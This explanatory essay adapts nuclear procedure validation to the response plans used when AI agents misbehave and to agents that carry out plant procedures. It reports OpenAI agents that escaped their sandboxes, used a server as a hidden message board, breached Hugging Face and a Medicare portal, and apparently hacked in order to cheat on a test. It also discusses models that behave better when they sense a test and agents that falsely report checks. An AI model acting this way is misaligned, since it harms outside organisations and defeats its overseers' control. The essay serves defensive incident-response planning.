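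This is a clear improvement, but manufacturers still have considerable discretion. The guidance is voluntary, and under it complex situations "may need" simulator tests. Once specialists judge that the indications are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis can assume that the pilots act successfully. Manufacturers may also assume that indications are fully available, apart from the failures they are meant to indicate. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, although nuclear risk assessments routinely do so. Avoiding a doubtful estimate is defensible, but treating the pilots' action as certain to succeed is also a strong assumption.

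Other changes have been slow. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. It set the same target for updating the rule on changed products, which determines the standards that a new version of an existing aircraft, such as the MAX, must meet. The FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) shows that an advisory committee the agency set up in April 2024 was still reporting on that rule in July 2026.

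### Who takes part and what they know

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) says that existing guidance calls for representative pilots without explaining in detail how to choose them. It fills in some of that detail, but its advice is not binding.

GAMA considers working airline pilots the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft. Manufacturers' test pilots know more about the design and are trained to spot its faults, so they are valuable early on but less typical as participants. GAMA would exclude a development test pilot who had helped with the design, the scenarios or the test plan. It recommends including some pilots with roughly the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000. Both pilots in a two-pilot crew should come from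 the same airline, so that differences between company procedures don't affect the results.

The recommended number is three to five crews, with more for unusual or complex designs. These can include crews from the regulator, whose pilots typically have experience of many aircraft types. If five crews each completed one run without a failure, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, by the same calculation as for the nuclear tests.

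If a test concerns only one pilot's response, GAMA allows a "confederate" to take the other seat. The confederate is a pilot who knows the script and can steer events towards the moment of interest, which gives the testers more control. This is a drawback when testing an emergency procedure, because real crews often recover by questioning each other, and a confederate who already knows the answer can't do that naturally.

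Like the NRC, GAMA wants participants well trained before the test, but it warns that dwelling on one alert during training could lead crews to expect that failure. A sensible training course would cover the whole system and give the test failure no more attention than the others. GAMA also points out that repeatedly putting working pilots through demanding failures can tire them, shake their confidence or teach them responses that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

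A plant with six crews could measure how much advance warning helps by giving each crew two different accidents. This constructed plan avoids using the same surprise twice:

| | First run, unannounced | Second run, announced |
|---|---|---|
| Crews 1, 3 and 5 | Leak | Power failure |
| Crews 2, 4 and 6 | Power failure | Leak |

Three crews face each accident unannounced and the other three face it announced, so the plant can compare their times for the same accident. The crews must not talk to one another between sessions. The announced run always comes second, so practice could account for part of any improvement. With three crews per condition for each accident, only a large difference would be detectable.

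In the leak scenario, testers should first work out everything the leak would trigger in the control room, including alarms for other systems and gauges that would start to disagree, and program all of it into the simulator. If they simulate only the falling water level, they will repeat Boeing's mistake. They should also run the accident from the least favourable starting point that the procedure allows. If crews can't complete the procedure from there, it needs narrower entry conditions, and crews who fall outside them need another procedure.

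## Testing the procedures people follow when an AI agent misbehaves

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. If an agent does something its developer didn't intend, somebody has to notice, stop it and warn anyone it has affected. At an AI company, the people on call do this by following an incident plan. The company can test that plan much as a nuclear plant tests an EOP.

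Two incidents in 2026, both involving agents that OpenAI was running internally, provide real response times. The intervals to measure are how long staff took to detect the problem, contain it once they knew, and notify the affected organisation.

### Three alerts and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws at the time. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

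Most details of the response come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which gives times in UTC. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests and found that agents were using a shared software server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

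The agents' activity knocked that server out late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after they opened a security incident. However, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board that responders had found eight days earlier.

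Early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, which would have made the repair look successful. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw.

Agents first extracted confidential settings from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and they were still taking source code on 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data.

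The third alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents took control of a host machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to change them, but it had already changed two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July.

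The alert that led OpenAI to the answer was therefore about a separate attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

All three alerts came on a weekend. The last came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Hugging Face also reported that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

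There is little independent evidence about how well OpenAI's responders performed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three alerts fall outside those dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, but Axios took this from OpenAI's own account.

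### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published figures. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

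Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI was reviewing old agent runs because of the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

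| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in to OpenAI noticing something wrong | 8 days 7 hours, through a separate attack | Up to 54 days |
| Alert to the first attempt to stop the agents | 5 hours 34 minutes | None, because OpenAI found the incident in old records |
| OpenAI realising its agents were involved to telling the other organisation | Same day | At least 29 days |
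| First break-in to telling the other organisation | 9 days | 83 days |

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay over Medicare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

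The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement, quoted by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. If four weeks of checking can still leave such a mistake, an early warning followed by corrections seems better.

Services Australia had not noticed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. An organisation that cannot detect a breach itself depends entirely on the developer to report it.

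### A procedure that starts with a symptom

On 27 June, the responders correctly diagnosed that the scanning came from an agent in a hacking test. They may have reasoned that such an agent was bound to probe things. If so, their diagnosis made a dangerous symptom look normal, as the crew's diagnosis did at Three Mile Island.

Investigators worked out the agents' apparent purpose only afterwards. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as inferring that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. A responder at five in the morning can't be expected to work that out. With a symptom-based procedure, the crew responds to what the agent has done and investigates its intent later.

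The following hypothetical procedure has one entry condition: an agent's run has connected to an outside address that isn't on its approved list. It opens with a caution, before the first step, that responders should pause the machines and not delete them, because deleting them would destroy evidence.

| Step | Action and expected result | Response not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the run. Its outside connections close. | Cut the network for the whole group of machines. |
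| 2 | Revoke every credential the run could use or copy. A test login with each one fails. | Disable the accounts that the credentials open. |
| 3 | Copy the logs to storage that no agent can change. The copy opens and covers the whole run. | Keep the machines paused and call the forensic specialist. |
| 4 | Search other runs for the same activity. There is none. | Pause those runs and repeat steps 2 and 3 for them. |
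| 5 | Telephone the owner of the outside system with the facts so far. A named person confirms receipt. | Call the national cyber security agency. |

Step 2 covers copied credentials because, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Revoking only the credentials issued to a run would have left those keys working.

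Step 2 can also interrupt other runs. Until July, many of OpenAI's research runs shared a single credential for the software server, so revoking it would have cut off all of them. A responder who discovers this during an incident may well hesitate. A walk-through would reveal the problem beforehand, and the company could then give each run its own credential.

### How much time the team has

The time limits for these steps should come from how quickly an agent could do harm, just as a plant's limits come from accident analysis. OpenAI's timeline gives three very different answers, depending on which event serves as the cue:

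| Cue | Harm | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet after the rebuild (8 July) | They extract Hugging Face's confidential settings | 76 hours 32 minutes |
| Security tool raises an alert (19 July) | Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| An agent uploads a harmful file to Hugging Face (11 July) | The file makes a server reveal confidential settings | 3 minutes |

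If the upload is the first cue, only an automatic block would be fast enough, because no on-call engineer could respond within three minutes. If the cue is the first outside connection, the team has more than three days to respond to the same attack. Choosing an early symptom as the cue therefore adds far more time than training people to respond faster.

On 19 July, the team took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. That was 2 hours 54 minutes after the secrets were read, so the time margin was negative.

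A company would be unwise to count on 76 hours next time. On 26 May, agents wrote a file to an outside platform 100 minutes after they first used the software server to reach the internet, though by another route. If the company took 100 minutes as the time available and applied the factor of two from the NRC's expert panel, the team would have 50 minutes to pause the run.

OpenAI's new arrangements come close to this. Software now monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after it is detected, plus the time it takes to stop the run.

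The new rule rightly requires responders to have positive evidence that it is safe to carry on. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be true, but it concerns only detection. On 27 June, a tool alerted people, but they let the test run. Only sending them an alert would show whether they would act differently now.

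### Running a drill without warning

The drill needs only a short, ordinary program with no AI in it. An evaluator starts the program in a sandbox, where it appears among the other runs. The program connects to a company-owned address that is not on the approved list. It then uses three planted credentials, which open only an empty account, and leaves a few messages on a shared server.

The evaluator should also reproduce the side effects of a real incident, such as a slow server and a second alert from another tool. A drill with only one alert would repeat the mistake Boeing made with the 737 MAX, when it tested pilots' responses to unintended activation of the MCAS flight control software without simulating the other cockpit alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger.

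Staff know that drills take place but not when. A controller who isn't on the response team watches throughout and ends the drill if a real emergency begins. A colleague plays the affected organisation and takes the team's calls. Nobody on the team may ask whether an alert is a drill until the drill has ended, because otherwise people would ask the same question in real emergencies.

Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, with the smallest team the rota allows. In at least one, the evaluator should disable the pause command so that the team has to use the right-hand column, which the validators at Robinson never tested.

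Shutting down a simulated nuclear reactor disrupts nothing, but if the team cuts the network for a group of machines, it may interrupt real work. The company can run the drill among jobs it can tolerate losing. Stopping them should still cause some loss, though, because the drill has to measure, among other things, people's reluctance to stop valuable work.

The limit for warning the outside organisation can come from the July attack too. After agents first extracted Hugging Face's settings, about eleven and a half hours passed before they ran their first command on its servers. A telephone call within four hours would have given Hugging Face time to act. A constructed drill might produce these results:

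| What the evaluator times | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to alert | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Alert to paused run | 30 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Alert to all three credentials failing | 60 minutes | Two failed after 55 minutes; the third still worked at the end |
| Alert to a usable copy of the logs | 2 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Alert to confirmation from the outside organisation | 4 hours | Email sent after 3 hours; nobody confirmed it |

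The team fails on three of the five measures. Interviews afterwards show that this was because the responder spent 25 of the 42 minutes trying to reach the researcher who owned the run, to ask whether it was supposed to connect to that address. The procedure didn't require this. The writers could add a line forbidding anyone to delay step 1 to get an explanation, then repeat the drill with a different person on call.

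The third credential matters more than the late pause, because an agent could still have used it. An evaluator who only asked the team whether it had finished could easily miss it. The evaluator should try every planted credential at the end, just as a plant's testers check that the reactor core is still under water.

The email was sent within the limit, but it counts as a failure because no one confirmed reading it. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would count as complete at 2.42 am on 10 September if sending a message were enough.

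### The six objectives again

The objectives in NUREG-0899 apply to an incident plan with few changes. A desk review can check the plan against the writer's guide and the company's list of systems. Engineers have to try to defeat each step to check that the plan is technically correct. OpenAI's repair of 6 July blocked the known way out, and a review of the repair alone could have found it correct, but agents soon found another way out.

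A procedure's usability depends on details of wording. In OpenAI's public description, paged responders "have the option to end the relevant experiments", but OpenAI also expects them to pause the activity if they can't "conclusively" rule out a real problem in time. The internal version may be more exact, but if it isn't, a tired engineer could reasonably read the first phrase as permission to wait. "Conclusively" also needs a definition, because colleagues could argue for half an hour about whether their proof is conclusive.

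For an incident team, the hardware to test includes software tools, and one of these failed Hugging Face during an emergency. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, and they now advise others to have one vetted and ready beforehand. Feeding an old attack log into the commercial models during a walk-through would have revealed the problem before the emergency.

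A step can also call for a tool that doesn't exist yet. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still developing a way to stop every test of a given type across the company. Until that tool works, a procedure that relies on it has the same defect as Cooper's step with the missing jumpers.

For the plan to match the staff, the person on call must be awake and have the authority to stop an expensive run without first finding a manager. The notification step may also involve far more organisations than the plan's author expected. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, according to Information Age. Telephoning that many would take a team and a prepared list of contacts.

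Testing the sixth objective, that the plan is likely to work, requires the drill. As with plant crews, a few successes are weak evidence. To support a claim that the plan fails less than 5 per cent of the time, a company would need 59 drills without a failure, which would take almost five years at one drill a month.

### A written protocol and a practised one

A company may be required to write an incident plan, to report incidents by a deadline, or to rehearse. Meeting one requirement doesn't show that it has met the others.

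OpenAI's plan of action is mostly about the first. It is adding to its existing incident plan a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer didn't intend. The protocol will set out which behaviours trigger an escalation, how staff escalate them, which teams respond, and who may decide to pause activity, notify outsiders or restart. These four parts are sensible and address real faults in the June and July responses, but OpenAI doesn't list a drill for the people who will use the protocol. Elsewhere in the plan, the company commits to regular automated tests of its security controls, which can show that an alarm works but not that anyone will stop a run when it sounds.

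The Australian government is considering whether to make companies report AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also reports that the company has promised to notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents.

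A legal reporting deadline would have helped shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would have done less to shorten the 54 days before that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. It also wouldn't have got the email read any sooner. Developers and agencies could easily test how quickly reports are read by sending a message marked as a test to the published address and timing the reply.

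A regulator who wanted evidence that a company practices its procedures could ask for the date of the last unannounced drill, the times measured in it, the corrections that followed, and the number of people on call. If the company objects that publishing this would help attackers, it could give the regulator the full record and publish only the times.

### Objections to testing in this way

A nuclear simulator is based on physics that engineers understand fairly well, but nobody has an equally reliable model of what an AI agent will do. A scripted program standing in for the agent won't look for another way out when the team blocks the first one. In July, the agents did find another way out, and a team that had practised only against scripts might have stopped looking once the rebuilt server was running.

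The first hour of the procedure doesn't depend on predicting the agent, so a script can test it. The team has to notice a connection, pause a run and revoke some credentials. For the later stages, a security specialist can play the agent and try to get back in while the team works. OpenAI and Hugging Face could also replay their detailed records of a real attack, although a recording, like a script, can't react to what the team does. A failed drill is good evidence against the procedure, but a pass is evidence only about opponents no better than the script or the specialist.

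The results also won't stay valid for long. A nuclear plant may keep the same pumps for decades, but an AI company changes its models and tools all the time, and OpenAI warns that accidental security gaps often appear when production systems change. The symptoms change more slowly, since an unapproved outside connection means much the same whichever model makes it. Companies can also replay the automatic part of the test, from the connection to the page sent to staff, every day without disturbing anyone. The human part needs repeating when something that people rely on has changed, such as the pause command, the rota or the paging system. Each result should carry a date, and managers should be wary of old ones.

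A company also cannot write a drill for a failure that nobody has thought of. Entering the procedure on symptoms is supposed to help, but the Medicare incident shows how easily an entry condition can be too narrow. That agent's job was to look things up on public websites, so its approved list could have included a connection to a public government portal, and the constructed procedure might never have started.

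The procedure needs a second entry condition, such as an agent making somebody else's server run commands. It also needs a third for incidents that staff discover in old records, because there is no longer a run to pause and the urgent work begins at step 5. An evaluator can easily run a drill for this third condition by planting a fictitious break-in among the records under review and timing how long the reviewers take to reach a named person at the affected organisation by phone.

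## Testing procedures that AI agents carry out

In some designs, an AI agent follows the emergency procedure, either operating the plant's controls itself or advising the operator who does. In a validation, the procedure's user is then a particular version of a model, or an operator and a model together.

Researchers have begun trying this on simulated plants. In the first three studies described here, the test subjects were graduate students and language models, and no licensed operators took part.

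### Finding a reading faster than people

In a digital control room, an operator may have to click through several screens to reach one reading. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this automatically. It uses a map of the control screens that lists each element's name, its position and the screens that lead to it. Given a procedure step, the software looks up the element in the map and clicks through the screens to reach it.

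The researchers compared the software with six graduate students on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors. Each of the 29 steps in the five procedures was to check whether a reading had a stated value, such as 13.86 megapascals. The fastest student won a reward. The software beat the students in every comparison.

This is good evidence that software can find a gauge quickly, but almost none about emergencies, because nothing was going wrong in the plant and no step moved a valve or started a pump. The comparison measured speed but not accuracy. If an upgrade moves a button, software that relies on a map of screen positions may click where the button used to be.

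The students made two errors, both on a step that specified a pressure of 7018684.0 pascals. Xiao and colleagues calculated a failure probability of 0.82 per cent for that step. At that rate, if each of the six students made the check once, two errors would occur in about one in 1,000 trials. But they chose the step because of the errors, and any of the 29 steps could have produced two, so the chance of two errors on the same step is nearer 3 per cent. That is still low enough to be a reason not to use the calculated figure in place of a trial.

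Records like these can help a procedure writer. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses them to flag steps where people often go wrong or sometimes take unusually long. It also counts similar names on a screen, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown". Software that matches words to buttons could also confuse such names.

### An adviser with a safety gate

In *NuHF-Claw*, the same group (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) built the map into an assistant for operators and tried it on a reactor shutdown procedure. One part of the assistant works out the clicks for each step. Another simulates the operator's mental processes to predict how long the step will take, and a language model estimates the chance of an error. A "safety gate" combines the estimates. The assistant may help with minor screen navigation when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it may only suggest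 an action, explain the danger and wait for the operator's approval.

The paper reports three graduate student participants in one place and six in another. It reports about three hours of data at 20 to 40 minutes per person, which three people could not have produced.

Xiao and colleagues say the predicted times and workload closely matched the participants' results. They don't report how people performed with and without the assistant, or describe a dangerous suggestion that the gate stopped. The surgical checklist trial is a good model for comparing performance with and without the assistant. To test the gate, an evaluator could plant wrong suggestions and count how many reach the operator. The researchers leave trials with working control room crews for later.

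The gate's logic also needs testing when operators are overloaded and time is short. The gate requests approval when it calculates that the operator is overloaded, which gives that operator another decision to make. The language model's risk estimate can take up to 150 seconds, longer than the time margin in the earlier example of the draining tank.

### Language models at a chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language-model agents act on a simulated plant and recorded what happened to it. The hypothetical plant makes acetone in a reactor, purifies it in a distillation column, and has 11 automatic safety functions that the agent cannot override. After a fault, the agent receives a diagnosis and information about the equipment. It can then propose up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed.

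There were 20 scenarios, from one failed pump to three faults at once. Without an agent, 18 ended with the plant stopping. Vyas and Mercangöz then tried four small models with five ways of checking each proposal:

- no check beyond whether the command was valid;
- approval by a second call to the same model;
- a 30-minute simulation of the consequences;
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and required procedure steps;
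- the rules and a simulation together.

| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No check | Second call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All the agents prevented some stops. The checks made a large difference only for Llama, the weakest model, which did worst when it reviewed its own proposals. A model that misunderstands a fault can easily misunderstand it again on a second reading. The checks mattered more in a different version of the experiment, where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. It had nine stops without a check and five with either the simulation or the rules.

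In one of those nine, a valid command did harm. A drum that supplies liquid to the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, but would have lasted about 46 minutes with no agent.

In a small follow-up, Vyas and Mercangöz gave the models more information, including an operating manual, but this didn't reliably help. In several trials, the models kept proposing to draw more liquid from a drum that was already running dry.

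The simulated plant also waited while the agent worked out its answer. The time margin gives a rough idea of how much that matters. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave 4.9 minutes for a decision:

| Model and check | Average decision time | Time margin |
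|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no check | 8 seconds | 4.8 min |
| GPT-5 nano, simulation | 118 seconds | 2.9 min |
| Mistral 7B, rules | 196 seconds | 1.6 min |
| Mistral 7B, simulation | 405 seconds | about −1.9 min |

These times are averages over all the scenarios, and a faster computer would shorten them. But the standby pump also has to start some time before the stop to prevent it, so the real margins are smaller, and a recovery that worked in the paused simulation could fail in a running plant.

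Of the three studies, OperAItor has by far the most evidence but is the furthest from a real control room. It ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, did not compare the agents with human operators, and used models far weaker than the best available in 2026. It also counts every stop as a failure, although an orderly shutdown may be the purpose of an EOP. NuHF-Claw is closer to a real control room, with a full-scope simulator and a person at the controls, but it has little evidence that the assistant helps. To count as validation, a test of any of these systems would need licensed crews, the plant's own EOPs, unannounced accidents, a running clock and pass marks set beforehand.

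### Benchmarks of written procedures

Benchmarks for office work test how well AI agents follow procedures on a larger scale. *SOP-Bench* (2025) has more than 2,000 tasks based on standard operating procedures from 12 fields, including healthcare, logistics and finance. Human experts wrote the procedures, AI systems generated the accompanying tools and data, and people checked the results. The agent must follow the procedure, using the tools provided, and produce an output that matches a known correct one.

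When every task has a known answer, a program can score thousands of runs, and two agents can do the same tasks. The scores are much less useful for evaluating an emergency operating procedure (EOP), because an emergency can get worse while the agent is reading, which doesn't happen in a task such as processing a loan application.

An average score can also hide whether an agent fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks. An agent that scores 90 per cent might have a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, in which case it would complete a given task eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time. Or it might always succeed on nine tenths of the tasks and always fail on the rest. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the plant can avoid using it for the procedures it fails. Testers could tell the two apart by repeating each task.

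### Three hundred runs for five dollars

Vyas and Mercangöz paid $1.58 in model fees for 100 runs with GPT-5 nano. At that price, 300 runs would cost less than $5, plus the computing time for the plant simulation. If none of the 300 runs failed, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent. No plant could show this with human crews, because crews are scarce.

That figure requires 300 independent runs. A tester who runs 20 scenarios 15 times each has only 20 different accidents, and the earlier correction for similar runs applies again. Here ρ measures how alike the repeated runs of one scenario are:

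| Similarity of repeated runs (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The case in the bottom row can be realistic. Three of the four models in OperAItor ran at "temperature zero", a setting that makes a model answer the same input in nearly the same way, so repeating a run mostly produces a copy. The tester learns more from 300 scenarios that differ in the fault's size, its timing and which readings go wrong with it, with a few repeats to catch intermittent failures.

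The bound also applies only to the mix of accidents in the test. If six of the 300 runs include a misleading gauge, the bound for accidents with misleading gauges is 39 per cent.

Human crews vary, so a step that confuses one crew may not confuse another. But if every plant in a fleet runs the same version of an AI agent, the agents may all fail at the same step.

### Retesting after an update

The 300 runs are evidence about one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools. In OperAItor, changing only the model, from Mistral to Llama, raised the number of stops without a check from 7 to 13. The rules prevented six stops with Llama but added one with Qwen. A plant therefore can't validate the rules once and assume that they will protect it from errors by the next model it installs.

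For a human crew, the NRC considers how much a change affects the work before it calls for a new validation. The effect of a change is harder to judge for a model, because nobody can tell from reading an update which steps it affects. Since the runs are easy to repeat, a sensible default is to repeat all of them after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools, the checks or the procedure. The plant's contract should also bar the supplier from changing the model without notice.

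Failure counts often won't settle which version is more reliable. Suppose the old version had no failures in 300 runs and the new one had three in 300. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would still occur in the new version one time in eight. Someone should read through the three failed runs. If the agent skipped the same caution each time, the plant has found a defect, even if the counts are inconclusive.

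Only the part of the test without people is easy to rerun. If operators work with the agent, an update can also change the behavior they have learned to expect from it, and checking for this requires a test with a crew.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test, just as pilots do better when they know which emergency is coming. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and that they took fewer covert actions when they did.

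An AI agent can find plenty of clues that it is being tested in a simulated plant. In every OPerAItor scenario the first fault arrives at minute 10, and most of the simulated Nine Mile Point accidents began at minute three. The scenarios and the records of every run are also public, so a later model may have learned from them in training. A plant should keep its own scenarios private and vary their timing.

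The main worry with procedures is a shortcut that the agent takes only when nobody seems to be checking, such as recording a valve check it never made. The evaluator should compare the agent's report with the simulator's log of what the agent opened and read. The rules in OperAItor apply a similar principle by accepting evidence only from trusted plant records, never from the model's own statements. These rules also need testing. When Vyas and Mercangöz gave them 20 proposals designed to be unacceptable, the rules blocked 12, and a validator would want to examine the other eight.

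A plant can also let the agent read live data without connecting it to the controls. The agent proposes each step, but nobody acts on its proposals, and reviewers compare them with what the crew did. If the agent follows procedures less carefully with live data than on the simulator, the simulator results overstate how well it would perform in the plant. Real emergencies are rare, so most of this evidence will come from routine work. Evaluators can search the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but the absence of such signs doesn't prove that it had no suspicion.

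### Handing over halfway

Agents cannot handle some accidents, and a person then has to take over partway through a procedure. OperAItor includes four such cases, and in each the condenser loses most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz calculated that no single action on their list would keep the plant within its limits. Their reference policy, which has perfect information and uses no language model, escalates all four to a person. The agents in the main experiment had no command for calling a person.

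These cases would make good handover tests because the agent has to give up early enough for a person to take over. The latest safe moment to hand over is the time available minus the time the person needs. When only the cooling fails, the plant stops 13.2 minutes later. If an operator needed 4 minutes to understand the situation and 2 to begin an orderly shutdown, the agent would have to call within 7.2 minutes.

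Doubling the operator's time, as the NRC's expert panel would, shortens the deadline to 1.2 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took 1.5 minutes just to confirm this kind of fault. A plant in that position should alert the operator and the agent at the same time, without waiting to see whether the agent can handle the fault.

To test a handover, the evaluator gives the operators ordinary work while the agent carries out the procedure on the simulator. At a point that varies between runs, the agent stops and calls for help. The evaluator times the interval from the call to the operator's first correct action, and notes whether the operator repeats a step, skips one or misses a caution that the agent had already passed. Other crews do the whole procedure by hand, and the evaluator compares the two groups from the same point in the procedure to measure how the handover affects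 the operators' performance.

In separate runs, the evaluator can freeze the simulator when the agent calls the operator, and ask the operator which pumps are running, which step comes next and what the agent has already tried. At least one run should include a mistake in the agent's summary, for example that a valve is shut when its indicator shows it is open. The operator should check the indicator before relying on the summary.

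The operator's job is harder when the agent doesn't call and continues down the wrong branch. The operator then has to notice the mistake and take control of a plant that may be in a worse state than if the agent had left it alone. In the run with the leaking drum, an operator who stepped in at minute 20 would have had 3 minutes before the plant stopped, compared with 26 minutes without the agent.

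### Simulated crews as test subjects

If models can follow procedures, they might also stand in for operators in a validation. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built simulated control room crews for human reliability analysis. They offer the method as a complement to existing ones and do not propose replacing real crews with it.

Each crew has three agents running on the same language model, with the roles and ranks of people involved in the accidents at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. A program feeds them events from the historical timeline, and they take turns discussing what to do. Afterwards another model reads the conversation and scores it on measures such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often its members suppressed doubts.

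The researchers judged the results by face validity, meaning how closely they matched what is known about each accident. A run passed if all its scores fell within ranges drawn from the historical record. For Three Mile Island, 10 of the 23 runs with usable scores passed (43.5 per cent), and another seven runs had no usable scores. For Chernobyl, 10 of 19 passed (52.6 per cent). In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the crew took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the accident.

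Simulated crews are attractive because a plant could run hundreds of them. A surprise scenario would work every time, since the agents start each run with no memory of the last one. The simulations also represent junior operators deferring to a senior colleague's mistake, which conventional reliability analysis gives little attention. Pressure from the senior agent passed down the ranks in every usable Chernobyl run but in only 11 of the 23 for Three Mile Island.

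The close match on time is much less impressive because another agent, the moderator, reads each round of conversation and sends hidden notes to any crew member who departs from history. In the Three Mile Island simulation, it most often corrected agents that had abandoned the mistaken diagnosis because of the evidence. In pilot runs without it, the agents found the right answer substantially earlier than the real crew did. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the unspoken pressures in a real control room. But the moderator enforces a known outcome, and a new procedure doesn't have one. Without a moderator, the simulated crew may be too capable and make a bad procedure look safe, but adding one lets whoever writes its rules largely decide how the crew will fail.

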